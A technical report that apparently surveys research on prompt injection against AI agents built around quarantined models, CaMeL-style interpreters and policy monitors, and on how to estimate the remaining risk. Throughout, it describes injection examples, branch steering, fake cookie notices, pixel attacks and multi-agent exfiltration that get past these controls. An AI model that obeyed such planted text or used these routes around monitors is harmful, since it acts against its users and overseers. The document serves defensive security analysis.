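# Estimating the residual risk of prompt injection in AI agents that isolate untrusted input

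## How does a quarantined model keep untrusted text away from a privileged agent?

In a prompt injection attack, a large language model reads text written by a third party, such as an email or a web page, and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attack does the most damage in AI agents, which are programs that let a language model act for someone by sending messages, making payments or changing files. Since 2023, researchers have been splitting such agents in two. One model reads the untrusted text but cannot act, while another plans and acts without seeing that text.

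Separating the quarantined model from the privileged agent stops many attacks because it removes their route to the agent, without relying on a model to recognise them. An email can still influence the agent without giving it orders. For example, it can contain a false date, which the agent may put in a calendar. Residual risk is the frequency and severity of the harmful influence that remains with all safeguards in place, and estimating it has to start from what the separation guarantees.

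### Why an agent confuses data with instructions

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats part of that text as a request to use a tool, an outside function such as a mail search or a calendar. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a minimal version. The developer tells the model to write `action:search_email` and some search terms whenever it needs to search the user's mail. Ordinary code scans the output for that pattern, runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt.

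At each turn, the program gives the model the conversation so far, and the model either requests a tool call or writes a final answer. After a tool call, the program appends the result to the conversation and starts another turn. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle the agent loop. Each turn, the program flattens the whole conversation into one string containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result.

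A language model receives its instructions and its data as one string, so text in the data can imitate an instruction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) represents the model's computation as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that states the task, d is the data and || joins two strings end to end. Nothing in the joined string forces the model to treat p as an instruction and d only as material to work on. Developers put separators between the parts, but the model still processes everything as one sequence, whereas a conventional program has isolated channels for different inputs (Wang, Li et al., *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026).

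The attack doesn't require much skill. Jacob and colleagues added two sentences to the end of software bug reports, politely asking for a new file called `pipipi.py`. An undefended coding agent running on GPT-5.2 created the file in 98.9% of runs.

Developers can train the model to ignore such requests, or train a separate classifier to catch them. Both measures help against known attacks but work poorly against attackers who study the defence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which such adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

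### One request through the dual-LLM pattern

Willison's dual-LLM pattern applies privilege separation, an idea from operating systems, to language models. Jacob and colleagues trace the idea to Provos and colleagues, who in 2003 gave a privileged parent process all the sensitive functions and made its unprivileged child processes go through a narrow interface to use them. In Willison's pattern, the *privileged model* takes the user's request, plans the task and can call tools. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text, has no tools and only returns answers. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores the results and handles the exchange with the user.

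For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarize the latest email, in which an attacker has written an order to delete the whole mailbox. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which responds with an instruction to fetch one email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller does this without showing the email's content to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a run of the quarantined model on the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1". At this point the controller replaces the variable name with the email's text and sends the result only to the quarantined model. It stores the summary as `$VAR2` and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the text to the user.

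The quarantined model may well follow the attacker's instructions, and Willison's design assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment". But it can't call a delete function, so the worst it can do is return a bad summary. The privileged model can call one, but it receives two variable names and none of the email's text.

The arrangement's security depends on the *handoff*, which is whatever passes from the quarantined model's answer to the plan or the privileged model. In the trace above, the handoff is a stored value that the planner cannot read. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those categories and then show it to the privileged model.

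Some systems called "dual-LLM", however, let the quarantined model pass free text to the privileged model. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of systems with several agents, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the privileged model reads the quarantined model's summary. A fixed prompt tells the quarantined model to leave out anything that looks like a directive. The defence therefore depends on the quarantined model following its instructions after reading the attack, which is the ability that prompt injection undermines. Willison warned against this arrangement in 2023, because a clever enough injection can make a model include the injection in its output. Anyone estimating the risk of a "dual-LLM" agent therefore has to check what the quarantined model passes to the privileged one, since the name doesn't guarantee that free text is blocked.

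### Tasks that depend on what the email says

The strict pattern handles a summary easily but has trouble when the next step depends on the content. Costa and colleagues formally define a task as data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one fixed final response, solves it whatever the data contain, and as data dependent otherwise. Sending a summary of three emails to a colleague is data independent if the planner can pass the summary along as a variable. Checking three emails for a meeting request, and creating a calendar event only if there is one, is data dependent.

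Data-dependent tasks are common in some lines of work. Costa and colleagues classified the user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. Only 5% of the office tasks were data dependent, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack. A planner that receives no information from the data cannot complete these tasks, so later designs give it a little and try to control what that information can do.

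*Control flow* is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions, and *data flow* is the movement of the values that those actions use. Willison's pattern protects only the control flow, so an attacker can still corrupt the value that goes into a correctly chosen tool call.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses both. Its privileged model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads untrusted data, and an interpreter then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line example, in which the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. An instruction injected into the channel cannot add a line to the program, but it can change the extracted address so that the message goes to the attacker.

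To catch this, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and anything the program computes from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". This is a *policy monitor*, meaning ordinary code outside the models that allows or refuses each tool call. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would stop the message in the example, but it would also stop the legitimate version of the task, in which Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

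A CaMeL program can contain branches, so it can handle data-dependent tasks if the planner foresees the cases, but covering them can require much larger programs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo. With the larger commercial models, the isolated agent kept at most 57% of the performance of an ordinary one.

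The planner in FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, picks one action at a time rather than working from a complete program. Every piece of data carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, and anything derived from several inputs takes on the most restrictive combination. The planner's context is labeled too, so if an untrusted email entered it, every later action would inherit the untrusted label and the monitor would block the consequential ones. To avoid this, FIDES stores the parts of a tool result that would change the context's label in variables hidden from the planner, and leaves the rest visible.

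For the meeting task, the FIDES planner uses a quarantined model to check whether the emails contain a meeting request, with the answer restricted in advance to true or false. The planner reads that answer and, if it is true, has the quarantined model extract the event details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. The true-or-false answer is, strictly speaking, untrusted data that has reached the planner. Costa and colleagues let a policy allow this because they judge that a single true-or-false value is unlikely to carry an injection.

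In tests on AgentDojo, by a corrected count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its monitor off, and none against FIDES with the monitor on. The 21 succeeded because, without the monitor, the planner could open an untrusted variable and continue acting. An ordinary agent with a monitor also blocked every injection, but its success rate on legitimate banking tasks fell from 99% to 38%, compared with 53% for FIDES with a monitor.

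The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against the monitored FIDES, and Costa and colleagues reached zero by removing such cases after inspecting them by hand. The cases they discounted included attacks that altered a text without changing the plan or leaking anything confidential. That is reasonable for judging whether an injection took control of the agent, but a falsified text can be the harm that matters for residual risk. The version they tested also left out the restricted true-or-false answers, so the result does not show how often an attacker can change one.

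### A handoff with no room for sentences

In type-directed privilege separation, a design by Jacob and colleagues, the quarantined model may return only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. It can return several of these values in an array, but the developer caps the array's length so that nobody can encode a sentence as numbers. The system can still pass free text as a variable that the privileged model cannot read.

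Three agents handle tasks that require the privileged model to react to untrusted content. The shopping agent uses product reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is, and the privileged model receives the medians. The calendar agent receives a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails. The bug-fixing agent receives more information: the category of bug, the likely scope of the fix, and a list of suspicious regions in the code, each identified by a file number and line numbers.

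The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, fell to zero in all three cases.

| Agent | Attacker's goal | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks solved without attack, undefended | Tasks solved without attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Stop the purchase of the right product | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
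| Calendar | Obtain private calendar entries | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | Create an unrelated file | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Bug reports explain problems in prose, so a planner that receives only categories and line numbers fixes far fewer bugs, as the last row shows.

The attack success rate of zero follows almost directly from the design, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge; they ran the tests to confirm it. Each test used one fixed text that gave the agent an order, which cannot pass through a channel that carries only numbers and list choices, although false information can still change which numbers and choices are sent. In the shopping test, the attacker's text claimed that the product was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page. A hostile reviewer could instead write that the product broke after a day, and the quarantined model, working as intended,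 would then return a low score. Jacob and colleagues place misleading data outside their threat model, and they concede that it could lead the quarantined model to return irrelevant information and make the agent less useful. Their attack success rate therefore covers only smuggled commands, not how often false content changes what the agent does.

### What the split guarantees, and on what assumptions

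*Twin Agent* (2026) groups all of these designs under privilege separation. Their core guarantee is that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this guarantee for CaMeL. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that uses the tools' results to determine which tools run and in what order. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never leaves a plan that depends only on trusted information, such as the user's instruction and the tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select among the plan's existing branches, but it "cannot introduce new control-flow paths". For example, an email cannot make the email assistant delete anything if the plan has no delete step.

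The guarantee depends on the plan. Some banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and a planner that took such a request literally would let an attacker who wrote text in the file direct the agent. In FIDES, which builds the plan one step at a time, the guarantee also depends on the monitor, because anything the planner has read can influence its next step.

This separation also depends on the surrounding software. Dongol's proofs about what an attacker can learn from agents of this type rest on seven assumptions, most of which also apply to control flow. A trusted interpreter has to run the plan, so that no model can skip or alter a step. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content has to go through the monitor, which has to approve a read before the content reaches a model. A new session has to clear everything a model retained from earlier untrusted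 text. Attackers must be unable to write to the sources the agent trusts. The other two assumptions limit what an attacker can observe, including whether the monitor has refused a call.

Real deployments break these conditions. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source, as Dongol notes, and clearing sessions doesn't help if a memory feature carries text from one session to the next. Willison adds that the user's own messages count as trusted, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, any injection in it bypasses the quarantine.

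Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate a less obvious failure, in which each agent's guarantee holds but doesn't extend to the system as a whole. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected request to send the data to an outside email address. The first agent read the database and the coordinating agent summarised the result, and both kept to their plans. The coordinating agent's program then pasted the summary into the instruction for a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent's planner treated the whole instruction as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

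On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% when a separate channel for data between agents was added. These rates are averages over five models.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Even if all the assumptions hold, an attacker can still exploit the email assistant's meeting task by sending a plausible request for a meeting that nobody wants. The quarantined model correctly answers "true" and extracts the attacker's date and guest list, and the calendar tool creates the event. Every step follows the plan, and the email contains no instructions to the model. This is an example of what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which an attacker supplies false observations that lead the agent down a branch its planner wrote for honest cases.

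A stricter monitor can narrow this opening. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted choice of action. This would block manipulated summaries, but also every honest summary of an outside email. Wang and colleagues find the same trade-off across the defences they review. Isolation looks good on benchmarks whose tasks the user specifies in full, but loses much of its usefulness when the agent has to act on what it reads. Developers who want a useful agent will let more information pass from the quarantined model to the privileged agent, which gives an attacker more to work with.

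Control-flow integrity determines which sequences of actions are possible. The risk from the harmful ones depends on how many hostile emails arrive, how often the quarantined model gives the answer the attacker wants, how often the monitor refuses the resulting call, and how much damage the call can do if it goes through. These factors have to be measured, and published results of zero successful attacks provide little evidence about them. Such results leave some uncertainty even about the attacks the architecture is meant to stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw no successes in 949 attack attempts per model against their best design, but the 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate extends to 0.4%.

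## What counts as untrusted input influencing the agent?

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to check the latest email and book a meeting if the email requests one. The email is a supplier's newsletter that requests nothing, but its last lines contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to report a meeting request for Friday at 3 pm. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, the assistant may book the meeting, and the user may turn down a client because Friday looks full. Each of these outcomes has its own probability, so an estimate must specify which one it covers. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) likewise argues that the definition of agent security determines which violations an evaluation can reveal.

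### Four events in one malicious email

The table lists four events involving the newsletter, from least to most severe, with invented counts. One event involves the reference agent, a hypothetical copy of the assistant that has the same plan and policy monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

| Event | In the example | What can still prevent the next event | Out of 1,000 such emails |
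|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience: the quarantined model obeys an injection | The model tries to report a meeting request | The model adds a sentence, and the controller accepts only "true" or "false" | 200 |
| Wrong handoff: a value passed to the plan is wrong | The plan receives "true" where an honest reading gives "false" | The plan books only free slots, and Friday at 3 pm is taken | 80 |
| Deviation: the agent does something its reference agent would not | The assistant books the meeting | The user notices the entry and deletes it | 50 |
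| Harm | The user turns down a client | | 5 |

With these numbers, the failure rate is 20% if failure means obedience and 0.5% if it means harm. A later event can also occur without the earlier ones. A quarantined model can misread a harmless newsletter and pass on a wrong value without obeying anyone. A stranger's plausible request for an unwanted meeting can cause harm even if the model reports the email correctly and doesn't obey it.

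Deviation is the most practical of the four to estimate, because tool calls appear in the agent's logs and a tester can compare them with what the reference agent would have done. It therefore serves as the top event, the failure whose probability a fault tree calculates. Counting obedience would overstate the danger, since the dual-LLM pattern assumes that the quarantined model will sometimes obey. A wrong handoff matters only if the plan uses the value. Harm depends on circumstances that a test of the agent can't reproduce, such as whether the user checks the calendar.

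*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, in which whether an action is a violation depends on its context. Deleting a file is fine if the user asked for a cleanup, but it is an attack if the instruction came from a web page. The paper defines an indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. The Friday booking meets both conditions. Checking them requires identifying which input the agent was following and what each action was for. Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions that would supply this information, but concede that perfect versions may not exist. Comparing the agent with a reference agent avoids tracing an instruction through the model, but the tester still has to work out what the reference agent would do.

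### Noninterference is too strict for a useful agent

The classical standard in computer security is noninterference. For influence, it means that two runs that differ only in the untrusted text produce the same trusted outputs. It also applies to secrets, where two runs that differ only in the user's private data must look identical to the attacker.

An email assistant that satisfied noninterference in everything it did would be useless, because a summary has to change when the email changes. The secrecy version has a similar problem. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that replies to anyone's meeting request with the times the user is free. The user wants this disclosure, but it violates noninterference.

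Satisfying the influence version limits what a working agent can do. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a programming language for agents and prove noninterference for it. Values carry labels, as in FIDES, and untrusted text can affect only those labeled untrusted. The agent may summarize an email, but it can't pass the summary to a tool that requires trusted input. The language therefore includes a command, `endorse`, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model assigns an email to one of n fixed categories, and the program endorses the chosen category. This gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence, or three bits for eight categories.

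Garby and colleagues also ran their agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the command removed. Successful runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, but a drop is to be expected because three of the sixteen tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which it cannot do without endorsing them.

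In work on secrecy, an older remedy is declassification, where a written policy lists what the agent may release. Dongol objects that someone has to write this policy for each task and that it describes what the agent may disclose rather than what an injection adds.

### Relative security compares the agent with its reference

Dongol's alternative, relative security, uses the agent's own behavior without injections as the policy. The idea comes from research on processors that execute instructions speculatively, before knowing whether the program needs them. A program is relatively secure if speculation leaks nothing that ordinary execution couldn't leak. For agents, the test works as follows:

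1. Take two runs of the deployed agent with the same attacker text and different secrets. If the attacker observes different things in the two runs, the agent has leaked the difference between those secrets.
2. Look for a text that would make the reference agent leak the same difference. This text may differ from the one in step 1, but it has to be the same in both reference runs.
3. If such a text exists, the leak doesn't count, because the attacker could have obtained the information without an injection. If none exists, the agent fails.

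An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can reproduce every one of its leaks in this way.

In the meeting-reply example, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the model obeys, so the attacker can now distinguish a free Friday from a busy one. But a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar, so the agent passes even though its model obeyed an injection.

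In the reset-code example, the agent also has access to a private reset code, and the injection tells it to include the code in its reply. The attacker can now distinguish one code from another. No email could make the reference agent send the code, so the agent being tested fails. The first verdict therefore holds only for the injection "send your calendar", because an agent that passes against one injection can fail against another.

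Relative security depends on which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not on how many attempts that takes. Dongol illustrates this with an agent that reads a guess and replies whether it matches a secret. An injection that makes the agent send the whole secret still satisfies relative security, because for any two secrets, some guess would distinguish them. If the secret were a four-digit code, an attacker might need 9,999 guesses to learn from the reference agent what the injection reveals in one message. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by requiring the reference agent's input to depend only on the attacker's text and not on the secrets.

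A monitor that refuses every call also passes, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor. Developers therefore have to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

### What the fence theorem covers

A fence is a rule that makes the monitor withdraw tools when the agent reads untrusted text. In Dongol's example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. If the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email, the call fails and the attacker doesn't receive the number.

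The fence theorem generalises this example. If, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever text its model treats as an instruction. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each logical step.

The theorem holds only if each injection causes at most one tool call, the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so that when it obeys can't depend on a secret, and the attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it but not their timing. A fence also blocks some legitimate tasks. For example, an assistant that has to reply after reading an email can't do so once the monitor has withdrawn the send tool.

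In a dual-LLM agent, an injection can't request a tool call, so the remaining danger is a corrupted answer, which Dongol analyses separately. In one case, the agent's plan is to have the quarantined model draft a reply using the user's private notes and the attacker's email. The model quotes the notes in its draft, and the agent sends it as planned. Labels like those in CaMeL prevent this leak however the quarantined model behaves, but they also block a harmless reply because it inherits the notes' private label.

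Dongol explicitly leaves out hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without leaking anything. The false Friday booking is an example, since the newsletter's author learns nothing from it. The framework also excludes multi-agent systems and probabilistic or quantitative guarantees. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. This appears to exclude FIDES, whose planner picks one action at a time.

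### Turning the comparison into a probability

A proof of relative security covers the worst behavior a model could show within the theorem's conditions, but estimating residual risk requires knowing how often a real model behaves badly. The top event is therefore any action the agent takes that its reference agent would not take on the same input. This definition is an adaptation made for this report. Dongol doesn't propose it, and the fence theorem does not apply to it.

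The adapted definition covers every action, including those that leak nothing, so the Friday booking counts. It also compares the two agents on the same email, whereas relative security lets the reference agent receive a different one. The meeting-reply case therefore becomes a failure, because the reference agent would have sent nothing. This is stricter than relative security, but a failure rate per email requires comparing the agents on the same email. Some of these failures will be disclosures that the user would have allowed, and an estimate of severity can discount them.

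Messages to the user count as actions, as they do for Siu and colleagues. Otherwise, the definition would miss an injection that made the assistant ignore a genuine meeting request and tell the user there was none.

In a dual-LLM agent, the reference agent is identical to the deployed one except that its quarantined model answers honestly. A tester can approximate the honest answer by removing the injection from the email and running the agent again. *AgentSecBench* (2026) similarly pairs a benign document with the attacker's version and randomly selects which one the model receives in each test. The attacker can't alter the model or the evaluator. Removing the injection works well when it is an instruction added to the end of a newsletter. It works less well when the attack and the legitimate content share sentences, because there is then no obvious clean version.

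#### Random output

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even the reference agent will sometimes misread the newsletter and book a meeting. Suppose the deployed agent books a meeting in 7% of runs and the reference agent in 2%. If a tester runs each agent once, only the deployed agent will book a meeting in 0.07 × 0.98, or 6.9%, of pairs. But if both runs used the reference agent, only the first would book a meeting in 0.02 × 0.98, or 2.0%, of pairs, so some of the apparent deviations are due to chance.

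Dongol deals with randomness by giving the compared runs a shared random seed, so that the model makes the same random choices in both. This is hard to reproduce with a real model, because a change in the text alters the probability of every later word. Comparing frequencies is easier. For an input x, the probability of deviation can be defined as

d(x) = Σₐ max(0, P_agent(a | x) − P_reference(a | x)),

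where a ranges over all the complete sequences of actions that a run could produce. In the example, d(x) is 0.07 − 0.02, or 5%. However one pairs the random choices of the two agents, they must differ in at least this share of runs.

If every run finishes, d(x) equals the statistical distance between the two agents' behavior. Garby and colleagues use the same measure to bound how much information a program with random output can leak when some of its runs never finish. They group outcomes that an observer can't tell apart before comparing probabilities. An estimate of deviation needs to group outcomes too, since two summaries that differ only in wording shouldn't count as different actions.

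#### Inputs that merely lie

The reference agent would also accept a stranger's plausible request for a meeting that nobody wants, so booking the meeting isn't a deviation, however much it harms the user.

Attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The reference agent would have paid as well, so neither run counts as a deviation, although the attacker received the money. Garby and colleagues consider such cases a limit of information-flow defences in general, and report that CaMeL's developers exclude the same attack from their threat model.

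Residual risk therefore has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm with deviation) + P(harm without deviation).

Harm without deviation is mostly ordinary fraud, and a human assistant with the same instructions would be exposed to it too. A risk estimate should include this harm, because omitting it would make an isolated agent look safer than it is. It should be counted separately from deviation, since the separation was never designed to stop it.

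Some texts, such as "Please treat this message as a meeting request", could be either an injection or a clumsy but honest request. Testers have to decide beforehand what an honest reading of such a text is, and the risk estimate will depend partly on that decision.

### What an attack success rate measures

A probability of deviation also needs a unit. The table converts an invented rate of 1% per hostile email into the other units, treating emails as independent.

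| Unit | What the rate describes | Further information needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected input | Chance that one hostile email causes a deviation | None | 1% |
| Campaign | Chance that at least one of an attacker's attempts succeeds | 100 attempts | 63% |
| Task | Chance that an ordinary task includes a deviation | 20 emails per task, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile | 0.02% |
| Year | Expected number of deviations | 5,000 tasks a year | 1 |

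An attack success rate can measure how often a single injected input succeeds or how often a campaign does, depending on how many attempts the testers allow. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the usual definition, the proportion of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published figures instead give the proportion of attack goals achieved, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. An attack success rate does not give the rate of successful attacks per task or per year, because a benchmark doesn't measure how often hostile emails arrive.

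Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to answer a forbidden request. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a competing method, but its own method could select the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other had only one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Even with p at 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

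The average success rate per attempt isn't enough for this calculation. An average of 1% could mean that every attempt on every scenario has a 1% chance of success, so at least one of 100 attempts on any scenario would succeed 63% of the time. It could also mean that one scenario in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, so 100 attempts would produce a success in only 1% of scenarios. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the randomness of a model's output. The average success rate for single responses stayed near 20% in most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

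The success rate of attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent depends heavily on which runs are counted. Two attacks succeeded, or 0.15% of all attacked runs. In about two-thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, however, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan would never contain. Excluding those combinations raises the rate to 2 in 423, or 0.47%. Both successes came from three runs of a single combination with one model, GPT-5.2. For an attacker who can choose that combination, the observed rate is two in three, though three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

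An attack success rate also measures something different from the probability of deviation. If an injection tries to steal a file but only causes a stray calendar entry, the agent has deviated but the attack has failed. An attack can also be scored as successful when the agent has not deviated. Garby and colleagues report that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted an attack on CaMeL as successful because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word.

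Scoring errors matter most when real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected measured attack success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge scores as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it scores as successes. With a true rate of 0.1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, testers would report a rate of about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported successes would be scoring errors.

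## By which routes can influence still pass?

Estimating how often an isolated agent deviates from its reference agent first requires a list of the ways it can deviate. Some routes use openings the design leaves on purpose, such as the true-or-false answer that tells the email assistant whether to book a meeting. Others exist only because somebody built or configured the system wrongly. The evidence ranges from hundreds of trials for some routes to a single worked example for others.

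### Free text that reaches the planner

Some agents let the privileged model read a summary written by the quarantined model. An injection can pass through the summary only if the quarantined model includes it and the privileged model then acts on it.

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured these steps separately. Each injection contained a unique code, and a logger recorded how far the code travelled. In the most relevant test, a reading agent opened a poisoned web page and wrote a summary into a shared memory, and a reporting agent used that summary to send a report. The code appeared in the summary in all 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini and all 8 with DeepSeek Chat. It appeared in 3 of 20 runs with GPT-5-mini (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 36%) and in none of 40 with two Claude models. Whenever the summary contained the code, the reporting agent included it in an outgoing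 call.

The result of this test depended entirely on the model that wrote the summary. The figures are rough, however. The injections were undisguised, and Wang set the models' randomness to zero, so repeated runs probably resemble each other more than independent trials would. The method also tracks only the code, so it would miss a false statement that survived in other words and would count a report that merely quoted the code.

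A research team's progress report, posted on the security research website SoS-VO, also describes how summarising agents often dilute or neutralise injections. The team then turned to automated optimisation to design injections that survive several stages. A survival rate measured with plain injections may therefore underestimate how often a determined attacker's injections survive.

*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread from agent to agent, shows that each time a model rewrote an attack message, the message's claim to authority weakened (for example, from a coordinator's directive to a peer's suggestion) and its technical directions became vaguer. Attacks that travelled as fixed links or files, which no model rewrote, stayed intact. A summary is a rewrite, so it offers some protection, but an agent loses that protection if its quarantined model copies passages word for word.

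*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tests summarising models on injections found in real web pages. The researchers sampled 100 distinct injections, asked several models to summarise the pages containing them, and checked by hand whether each model followed the injection. The resulting rate of obedience is realistic, but estimating the risk also requires knowing what share of the summaries that follow an injection would change what a planner does.

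Summaries can also contain false instructions when there is no attacker. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies agents that summarize their own work partway through a task to shorten their context. It examines whether the summary adds rules that the original record doesn't support, which the agent will later treat as its own memory. A reference agent can make this mistake too, so testers have to subtract such cases before they attribute a deviation to an injection.

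### False answers that choose a branch

Branch steering needs no free text. It succeeds only if the quarantined model gives a false answer, the plan contains a branch that serves the attacker, and any monitor allows the actions on that branch.

Foerster and colleagues studied this route in their computer-operating agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes programs that check the screen before they act. A quarantined vision model describes the current screen. Another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then takes the matching branch. The test represents a worst case because there was no policy monitor. But a monitor would have had little information to use, since the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do, unlike a call that sends an email to a named person.

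The isolated agent is less useful than the reported 57% suggests, because that figure counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked. Foerster and colleagues tested the agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, it attempted 109 tasks, apparently the ones that the ordinary Claude agent had solved. It solved 62 (57%) with five plans and 31 (28%) with a single plan. With UI-TARS, a smaller open model, the isolated agent did slightly better than the ordinary one, solving 29.0% of all tasks with three attempts, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary agent.

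Foerster and colleagues then built two attacks that each begin with an advertisement on a page the agent visits. They assumed an attacker who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. One attack displays a fake cookie notice inside the advertisement. Plans routinely include a step that dismisses such notices, so the agent clicks the fake one and lands on a site the attacker controls. The other attack alters the advertisement's pixels so that the vision model returns false but plausible coordinates for whatever the plan requires it to find.

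Both attacks succeeded against redundant checks. One check compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. It stopped the fake notice in static Google advertisements, where the code labels the frame as an advertisement, but not in HTML5 advertisements. In the other check, an independent model verified the answer against the screenshot and the instruction. This model could not reliably tell fake cookie notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks. The pixel attack got past it even at a setting strict enough to raise many false alarms.

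These results show that the route exists and that a second opinion doesn't close it. They do not give a rate, because the researchers built the attacks to expose particular weaknesses and measured detection of the fake notices in only ten runs. The altered-pixel attack meets the definition of deviation, because an honest reader of the screen would not report the coordinates those pixels produce, and the reference agent would therefore behave differently. A convincing fake notice might fool an honest reader too, in which case the harm would be classed with ordinary fraud.

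The danger also varies from branch to branch. Foerster and colleagues argue that an attack becomes harder as it requires more false answers and a closer match to a specific plan. An attacker needs only one false answer to trigger a generic step such as dismissing a cookie notice, but would need several coordinated ones to redirect a transfer of funds.

### Choices from a fixed list

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that writes no text. The calling program describes a situation and supplies a list of options, and Jev returns its choice and a probability for every option. Hostile text may make Jev choose the wrong option, but it can't make Jev return one that isn't on the list.

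Wu and Lim built 510 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark by combining 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks. In each case, Jev saw the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, which contained the attacker's text. Jev could complete the user's task, call the same tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted. It chose the attacker's tool in 9 cases, or 1.8%.

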